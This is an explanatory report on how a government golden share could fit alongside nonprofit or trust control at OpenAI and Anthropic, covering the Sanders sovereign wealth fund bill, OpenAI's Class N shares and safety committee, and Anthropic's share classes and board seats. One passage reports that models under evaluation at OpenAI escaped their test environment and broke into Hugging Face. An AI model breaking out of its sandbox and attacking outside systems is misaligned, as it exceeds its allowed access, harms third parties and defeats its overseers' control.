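# Combining a government veto with nonprofit or trust control of an AI lab

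## What a government special share is, and what it would have to fit with

A government special share, or golden share, is a share in a company that lets a state veto named decisions or appoint directors, usually with little or no claim on the company's profits. The British government made the device familiar in the 1980s, when it privatized state companies and kept a single £1 share in several of them. In the best-known recent American case, the federal government approved the sale of U.S. Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel on condition that the government receive a golden share (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026).

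In 2026 a senator, the president and at least one AI company all talked about the government owning part of the leading AI labs. That raises the question of whether a government could hold a special share in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. At both companies, someone other than the investors chooses most or all of the directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, does so at OpenAI, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of Anthropic's board. A government share would have to work alongside both bodies.

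### Money, appointments and vetoes

There are three ways to hold power in a company, and they can be hard to tell apart because ordinary shares usually combine them.

Economic ownership is a claim on a company's profits, and on whatever remains if the owners sell the company or wind it up. An appointment right is a right to elect or remove directors. Directors hire the chief executive and approve large decisions, so the holder of an appointment right can influence everything the company does. But the holder cannot dictate any single decision, because directors owe their duties to the company and sometimes disagree with whoever chose them. A veto is a right to stop a decision, but not to order a different one.

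A share can give its holder a veto without paying a dividend. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. A government that seized all of them would owe the owners $200 million and would then control the company. Suppose instead that the same company issues one extra share to the state for $1. This share pays no dividend and has no vote at ordinary meetings. Its only important term is that the company may not sell its main laboratory without the holder's written consent. Suppose the company also issues a share to a trust. This share pays no dividend either, but it lets the trust elect three of the five directors.

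A buyer offers $150 million for the laboratory. All five directors and the holders of all 100 million ordinary shares vote to accept, but the state refuses its consent, so the sale cannot go ahead. The state paid a dollar for this veto and would have received none of the $150 million.

The special share lets the state block a sale of the laboratory to any buyer it dislikes, but not start a sale to one it prefers. Only the board can open talks with a buyer, and the trust decides who holds the majority on the board. The trust can replace three directors if it dislikes the company's direction, but it cannot veto a sale if those directors unexpectedly vote for one.

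Someone can also get a veto by holding enough ordinary votes. If a company's rules require two-thirds of the votes for a merger, anyone with slightly more than a third can block one. A holding that size is called a blocking minority. Unlike with a special share, the holder has to pay for it, and the veto covers whatever stockholders vote on rather than a specified list of decisions.

### The companies it would join

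OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. The directors decide how much weight to give each. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, but stockholders can if together they hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth, if that is less). A government that wanted a PBC to put national security first would therefore get very little from the PBC form and would need a right of its own.

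Unlike most PBCs, the two labs have a body that sits above the board. Under foundation control, a nonprofit holds the shares that carry the power to choose the directors. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so nobody can take it over by buying it. Its own directors must serve its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court if they do not. A purpose trust plays a similar role. Its trustees hold property to advance a stated purpose rather than to benefit named people, as they would in an ordinary trust. Because there are no named beneficiaries who could sue, the trust document usually has to give somebody the standing to enforce it. The LTBT is a purpose trust, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

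"Mission body" here means either the Foundation or the LTBT. Each holds power mainly by appointing directors. At least over time, this also lets it block a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation, because the board has to approve these first and a majority chosen by the mission body can refuse. At Anthropic, the founders also hold a special share of their own, the Class F share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concludes from the company's stock-market filing that the founders will largely run the company through this share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the LTBT.

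### What politicians and companies proposed in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made the most detailed proposal, and the only one with a legal text. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), numbered S. 4825 and introduced on 18 June, would tax large AI companies once in stock, though later share issues would trigger the tax again. The tax would be the amount of stock that leaves the Treasury with 50% of the company's equity. A company with 100 million shares outstanding would issue another 100 million to pay it. Companies would have to issue the new shares whatever their certificates of incorporation provide. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics.

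Under this proposal, a seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and place as many representatives on each company's board as the shares allow. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes the commission using those votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. The bill creates no veto over named decisions, but a large enough stake could have a similar effect. A holder of exactly half the votes can defeat any resolution that needs a majority of all votes, but cannot pass one alone. Stockholders vote on things like mergers and the election of directors, but not on whether to release a model, so the commission would depend on its board representatives to influence that kind of decision.

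The bill is also the only proposal whose text directly conflicts with the mission bodies. The company would have to hand over a proportional number of shares in each class, and the definition of equity covers all stock, with no exception for shares that carry power but no financial rights. Read literally, that includes the special shares the Foundation and the LTBT use to choose directors. If a class consisted of one share, the company would have to issue a second to the Treasury, and the government and the mission body would each hold half of the same appointment right. The bill has no rule for what happens if the two vote for different people.

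A separate part of the bill would give each company 90 days to cut its ties to other businesses. No entity engaged in any other business could hold an AI company, and no director of an AI company could also serve an entity that is not one. Whether a foundation that gives grants is "engaged in any business" seems open to argument. The ban on shared directors is much clearer, and it would force anyone on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company to leave one of them. The government's representatives would have a duty to act for worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill would protect them from any claim that in doing so they had neglected the PBC balance. Two groups of directors on the same board could therefore lawfully serve different purposes.

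The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged passage unlikely while Republicans control Congress. BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists no step after the bill went to committee on 18 June, and Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, still described it as a proposal on 5 November. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service.

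OpenAI suggested giving the government a much smaller stake, of 5%, the Financial Times reported in early July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would have had to give similar stakes, and the shares might have gone to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier floated public equity without the board positions in the Sanders plan, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). Nobody reported a veto either, and it is unclear from the coverage whether the 5% would carry ordinary votes. Such votes would hardly matter, since the Foundation's shares choose the directors and 5% is too little to block much else.

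A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary, and the resulting article, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, added that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, a critical review from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, says the act would have to create a sovereign wealth fund, give an agency authority to receive the shares, and set rules for selling them and spending the proceeds. Congress had not passed such an act by early November, when Wu was still describing the 5% as something Altman had proposed.

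President Trump's remarks are harder to pin down because they never became a plan. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In an interview that TIME (2026) published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His answer implies that the government held no shares in them at the time.

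He did not mention votes, board seats or vetoes. If the deal followed the Intel model, it would include no seats. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker and took no board representation, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes. But the same administration negotiated a veto through its U.S. Steel share, so it could seek one here too.

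Anthropic seems to have stayed out of the talks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported this on 6 July, and Stan wrote in October that both sides had denied any discussion. However, American Action Forum reports that Trump said he had discussed "partnerships" with AI companies, including Anthropic, though he may have meant something looser than shares. Anthropic does not oppose the general idea. The findings at the start of S. 4825 quote the company's own proposal for a sovereign wealth fund, which would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth.

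### Sharing profit is a different job

Apart from the Sanders bill, these are proposals to share profit. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a government should use separate means to share the wealth and to steer the companies. It points to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. The stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener, and the essay argues that dependence on them has inhibited the Norwegian government from acting on climate. Axios observed that a government with OpenAI stock would similarly have a financial interest in its own decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The sums are large enough to matter. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the Intel stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and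 roughly $41 billion after a sell-off.

A special share with no financial rights avoids that conflict, which is a point in its favour. But it is a different kind of legal object from anything in the wealth-sharing plans. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) quotes Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who say an advantage of their scheme for paying tax in equity is that the company would create no new form of security. A special share is a new form of security, so someone has to write its terms from scratch and fit them to the terms already in place.

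Some objections to government stock also apply to a special share. American Action Forum warns that a government with people on the boards of competing labs would be tempted to manage the whole industry, and the Sanders bill forbids its commission from voting in ways that coordinate competitors. A government with a veto at both OpenAI and Anthropic could do some of the same harm by refusing one company what it had allowed the other.

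No government veto share in either company was publicly known by mid-November 2026. A lack of news coverage is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since a reporter could miss a clause in a long filing. But the absence of such a share would fit with Porcaro, who wrote in the week Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public and treats federal control of the company as a risk that its filing may have omitted. The companies' certificates of incorporation are better evidence, because a Delaware company must set out a share's special rights in its certificate or in a document filed under it.

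### Two holders, two principals

A government special share in OpenAI or Anthropic would add a second holder of blocking power, accountable in a different way from the existing one. The Foundation is bound by its charitable purpose, which attorneys general enforce. The LTBT's trustees are bound by the purpose in their trust document. A government holder would answer to a president or to Congress, so an election could suddenly change its position on the company.

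Suppose a lab badly needs money and has two offers, one from a Gulf state's investment fund and one from an American arms manufacturer that wants a say over how the lab's models behave. The government refuses the first on national security grounds, and the mission body's directors refuse the second because it conflicts with the purpose they serve. Both refusals are lawful, and each is reasonable given whom the government and the directors answer to. But the company still has no money, and neither the government nor the mission body has the power to order a third option.

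## Who can already block decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for its research. In December 2024 it proposed a structure that would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake and no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed it to change the plan, and OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

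Someone can already block most of the decisions at OpenAI that a government seeking a special share in the company might care about.

### The Foundation's stake

The Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025.

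The Foundation's stake has almost certainly fallen since then. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). If the valuation includes the new money, the new investors got about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion* (UNN, 2026). That would reduce the stake by only about another 0.2 percentage points.

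This estimate assumes that the Foundation bought none of the new shares, and it ignores any stock OpenAI issued to staff, which would lower it. But 22% of $852 billion is about $190 billion, which is consistent with a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who opposed the original restructuring plan. They valued the stake at close to $200 billion.

### How Class N works

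Dilution reduces the Foundation's financial stake but very little of its control, which comes from a separate class of shares called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Either action needs only a vote of the Foundation's own board, not a stockholder meeting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

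The other stockholders cannot appoint directors, but they have some power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reads the company's certificate of incorporation as letting stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to one-third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes against, removing a director takes about 86% of the other stockholders' votes, down from 90% when the Foundation had 26%, so Microsoft would probably have to vote in favour. On a board of nine, stockholders could remove three directors they thought too cautious, but the Foundation could then replace them with equally cautious people.

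Class N also comes with vetoes. Under the California agreement, the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate that states its mission
- agree to or complete a sale of the company, or of material assets of the group as a whole
- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue shares that can vote on the election of directors, apart from certain uses of its Class B common stock
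- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N

A government share that elected even one director would therefore need the Foundation's approval. It is less clear whether a share with a veto but no vote on directors would. If the share let the government block a sale of the company, the Foundation would keep its own veto over sales, and the government's veto would restrict every stockholder. The company could then argue that Class N had suffered no disproportionate harm. The Foundation could reply that it had been the only holder with this power and no longer was. In practice the argument might not matter much, because the Foundation could replace directors who tried to create the share against its wishes.

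### The Safety and Security Committee

None of those six vetoes covers the release of an AI model. The power to block a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It is now a committee of the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer.

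The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California agreement required the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

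A separate rule allows the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. If delaying a model to fix its safeguards would cost the company $2 billion in sales, the directors may not take that loss into account. When they decide whether to buy a smaller company, they can consider the cost, because the ordinary PBC duty to balance interests applies. OpenAI has not said publicly where it draws the line between the two kinds of decision.

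The rule also excludes "any other interest". Read literally, this phrase covers the national security interests of the United States, except where they coincide with the benefit of humanity. A director appointed by the government would be bound by the same rule.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two model delays, had caused others by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The two delays are weak evidence against his claim, since the public does not know when or why they happened.

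In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's September review, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI patched a server that the agents had crashed and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems.

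None of these was a decision to release a model, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the attack, whether the committee or the government held it. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, so it could perhaps have intervened, but only if it had known what was happening.

The same review found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. But the California agreement requires the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the Foundation seems partly responsible. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

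### Two boards, mostly the same people

When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, CEO of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the bank BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, but he has only an observer's seat at the company. If nobody has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

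Christiano's appointment came shortly before a deadline set by both attorneys general, who had required a second director to serve only the Foundation within a year of the restructuring. Under California's text, this would be a "current" Foundation director, which seems to mean that someone would step down from the company's board, but OpenAI brought in a new person. According to Delaware's summary, the requirement is only that two directors serve on the Foundation's board alone. It would be surprising if California objected to the difference.

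The overlap between the two boards makes the Foundation's vetoes weaker than they look. Suppose the company's nine directors agree to sell it. The Foundation must then approve the sale, but nine of the eleven people voting have already voted for it. They owe different duties in the second vote and should reconsider, and the agreements require annual training on this. But it is hard for people to overrule themselves. Not For Private Gain argued in a 2025 statement that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, Class N would mostly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

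The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. According to the same statement, this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano also works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the U.S. Commerce Department. This does not give the federal government a vote at OpenAI, because on the Foundation's board he owes his duties to its mission, and the government has no right to choose his successor.

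### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce the Foundation's charitable purpose because it is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. A year later she issued a Statement of No Objection in return for commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had signed a similar agreement the day before.

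Many of the Foundation's powers described above are conditions in these documents. OpenAI also promised continuing oversight. Members of a committee of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
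- a change to the company's mission
- a change to the certificate that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of Class N in some other way
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The California agreement requires the Foundation to notify the attorney general of a deal but not to get his consent, so he has no veto. If the Foundation wants to approve a sale of the company, for example, it has to send him notice, and the 21-day notice period does not begin until that notice contains all the material facts. He can ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The sale can then go ahead unless he goes to court and persuades a judge that it breaks the agreement or charity law.

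If the attorneys general do nothing, a decision therefore goes ahead, whereas the holder of a special share can usually stop a sale by staying silent, without first having to prove anything to a judge. But a lawsuit, unlike a veto, might lead a court to order the Foundation's directors to act. The attorneys general could sue if those directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Such a case would probably be hard to win, because judges tend to defer to directors who considered a decision carefully.

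The attorneys general came closest to having a veto during the restructuring. OpenAI wanted assurance that the attorneys general would not sue, and they used this leverage to keep the nonprofit in control. They have less leverage now that the deal is complete. They can still go to court, and their non-objection depended on OpenAI meeting the conditions, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* points out. But a court would find it very difficult to undo the whole restructuring after investors have put in more than $130 billion.

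### A state official is not a federal shareholder

An attorney general is a government official but has a different job from a federal holder of a special share. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents the charity's beneficiaries, whom her office describes as "all of humanity". Formally, then, she represents everyone's interests, including those of people in China, while a federal holder with a national security mandate would represent the United States.

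If OpenAI had a model that was extremely good at finding software flaws, the Safety and Security Committee might approve its release to hospitals and banks around the world. A federal holder of a government share might still block the release because American intelligence agencies would rather keep the flaws secret. An attorney general would have no reason to object if the release served the mission, and could ask why the Foundation had accepted a share that let Americans deny the benefits to everyone else.

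The attorneys general could also get involved when the government's share was created. If the share materially reduced the rights of Class N, the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to it. If the 5% stake OpenAI proposed came out of the Foundation's shares, the attorneys general, who protect charitable assets, would have an obvious reason to ask what the charity was getting in return.

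### November 2023

The clearest test of the nonprofit's power came before any of these agreements existed. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. The board was entitled to do this, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft had offered to hire him and any employee who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board. In the settlement, Sutskever and two of the other directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats, while the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed.

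The board gave way, though no court had overruled it, because insisting would have left it in control of a company with almost no staff. Pressure from employees would probably work even better today. In 2023 the press reported that the nonprofit's stake was about 2%, whereas the Foundation now has well over $100 billion to lose if the employees leave.

A veto is less exposed to this pressure than a power to dismiss someone. If the government blocks a sale, the company carries on as before, with its staff in place. But Microsoft's offer would have moved most of OpenAI's employees to another company without a merger, a sale of assets or issuing new shares. A special share that covered only those transactions would not have let the government block the move.

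### What a lawsuit or a stock-market listing could change

Musk's lawsuit could have forced a major change in OpenAI's leadership, but it failed in 2026 because he brought it too late. His lawyer has said he plans to appeal.

A listing seems more likely to change the structure. OpenAI confidentially filed for one in June 2026 but had postponed its plans by November. Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, since Class N could stay in place. But bankers or investors might ask OpenAI to weaken Class N before a listing. That would require the Foundation's written approval and, if the change was material, notice to the attorney general. The committee's approval right might be more vulnerable because it rests on an unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both Class N and the approval right will survive a listing.

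The table below shows who can block decisions at OpenAI under the published terms. Investors may have further rights in private contracts, and antitrust authorities can challenge a sale, as they can at any company.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can stop it | Role of the attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | The company's management, under its board | The Safety and Security Committee; the company's board | Can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission |
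| Sale of the company | The company's board, then a stockholder vote | The Foundation, by withholding written approval; the board; stockholders, if too few vote in favour | 21 days' notice to California before the Foundation consents; can sue |
| New shares | The company's board, up to the number the certificate allows | The Foundation, for Class N and most shares that vote on directors; for ordinary investment rounds, only the board | Notice only if Class N loses rights or control changes |
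| Change to the certificate | The company's board, usually followed by a stockholder vote | The Foundation, if the change affects the mission or disproportionately harms Class N; the board, for any change | 21 days' notice for changes to the mission or material cuts to Class N; can sue |
| Removal of the CEO | The company's board | Nobody has a formal veto, but the Foundation can replace the directors; in 2023 staff and investors forced a reversal | No specific role |

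## Who can already block decisions at Anthropic

At OpenAI, the Foundation chooses the directors and holds written vetoes over several decisions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors but has almost no publicly known vetoes, while seven of the company's founders control a majority of the votes on nearly everything that goes to stockholders.

The founders' majority is new. The first confidential draft of Anthropic's registration statement for a stock-market listing contained no special share for the founders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), and the company added one in a later draft. Anthropic filed the statement publicly on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest listing on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at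 $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A government that wanted a special share would now find two special shareholders already there, the trust and the founders, whereas in early 2026 it would have found only the trust.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
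|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes the "Class T directors", a majority of the board; no vote on general stockholder matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than those founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
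| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Full |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry almost no votes and are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, but any Class N shares they own give them no vote on general matters. If they sell those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares convert to Class A and the buyer can vote, but Class A holders as a group still have only 49.9% of the vote.

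Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, again as non-voting Class N stock, so the shares carry no right to choose directors. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large financial stake in OpenAI, the LTBT's trustees have no such stake in Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to stand up to investors or staff.

### The founders' company

Founder LLC's seven members are Dario Amodei, who is chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president, and five other founders. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, except on some decisions that need a higher threshold. The share's weight adjusts automatically to stay at 50.1% when Anthropic issues new stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that founders could give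 away 98% of their own stock and keep their say over the Class F share.

The seven founders also have ordinary votes. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, including some stock options. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share, which implies roughly 13 billion shares outstanding. The founders therefore own about 13% of the company and a larger percentage of the voting shares. Voting together, they probably have at least 56% of the general vote.

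The founders' votes let them defeat a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation when it reaches the stockholders. Unlike a veto holder, they can also supply the majority needed to pass one. But the board has to approve either measure first, so the founders cannot pass it with their votes alone.

A government special share would normally require a change to the certificate, and the founders could block that change even if every other stockholder wanted it. The exception would be if the certificate already lets the board create new kinds of preferred stock without a stockholder vote, as the certificates of many listed companies do.

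If no four founders agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. For example, Anthropic's board might agree to a merger that three founders support and three oppose, with one abstaining. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the merger, 60% of the Class F vote does too, so the Class A holders in effect decide the matter.

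The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it begins to expire if fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes back the share without payment 450 days later. Class A holders then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but only about a third of the board comes up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An investor who bought most of the stock would therefore need more than one annual election to replace those directors. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors throughout.

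### Who chooses the board

When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and that number was due to rise to three. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four. Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors holding preferred shares elected the remaining director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes this seven-seat board, based on the certificate then in force.

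That gave the trust a majority of the seats, but one of its directors resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. This left three directors in the trust's seats and three in the others. The certificate gave Amodei, as chief executive, an extra vote to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. By leaving the seat empty, the trust gave up its majority and let him settle most questions on which the two groups disagreed.

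The listing made the trust's majority less secure even when every seat is full. An Associated Press report on Boston 25 News gives the new arithmetic:

- the trust elects three directors on its own
- the other stockholders elect three, and since the founders have 50.1% of that vote, they can choose all three
- the trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control

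On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic writes that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of directors. The condition on the seventh seat is probably one reason for the word "generally". Some coverage, including that of The Tech Portal, credits the trust with four of the seven seats without qualification.

Suppose the trustees want to replace Amodei as Anthropic's chief executive. They cannot dismiss him themselves, but they can replace their three directors with people who agree. Those three then need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sides with Amodei, the motion fails by four votes to three, and the trustees cannot remove that director unless the nominating committee lets them.

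If the seat is empty, the committee can keep it empty by turning down every nominee. The vote is then three to three, and a tied motion normally fails, so the founders can probably protect the chief executive from the trust if their three directors stay loyal.

The founders do not control the board either. Their three directors also need a fourth vote, and only the trust can nominate the person who might provide it. The trust and the founders can therefore each veto a candidate for seventh director, and whoever gets the seat may become the board's most powerful member. A government with the right to appoint an eighth director would change this balance considerably.

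Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees might have to remove directors to get their way and "may not be able to remove a majority". This seems right as long as a founder-controlled committee controls access to the seventh seat. The trust could still have substantial influence, since the trustees will have proposed the seventh director, who may well share their views. But anyone designing a government share should not assume that the trust can always stop a board decision.

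The trust's power to elect a majority of the board helped create this problem. That power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which don't require such companies to have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both seem to hold seats that the trust fills. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the committee does not appear to have the right to halt a model's release, so the trust's influence over a release seems to depend on persuading the board or changing the board's members.

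### Who picks the trustees, and what they learn

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees in office have chosen their successors, who serve one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside counsel when it designed the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment. This duty lets the company give its views but does not let it veto an appointment.

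Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and none of these four is best known for work on AI. Stubbs sits on a panel of scientists that advises the government on national security, but the government has no say in whether he stays a trustee.

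Few outsiders can protect the trustees' independence. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust in court to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. These are the parties the trustees are supposed to keep in check, so it is hard to see who would sue if the trustees were too timid. California and Delaware probably cannot use the charity powers they used at OpenAI, because the trust is not set up as a charity.

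The trustees have a right to ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or when the burden of meeting a request would far outweigh its benefit.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important actions. Relying on the certificate from before the listing, loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. Suppose Anthropic plans to transfer a copy of its best model to a foreign cloud provider. The trustees would hear about it beforehand and could replace up to three directors before the board voted. This would help if the seventh director was undecided, but the trustees could not stop the transfer if the other four directors were determined to go ahead.

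### How stockholders can override the trust

The lawyers who designed the trust also gave stockholders a way to override the trustees. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this third way a "failsafe" against the trustees, and say the required supermajority grows over time.

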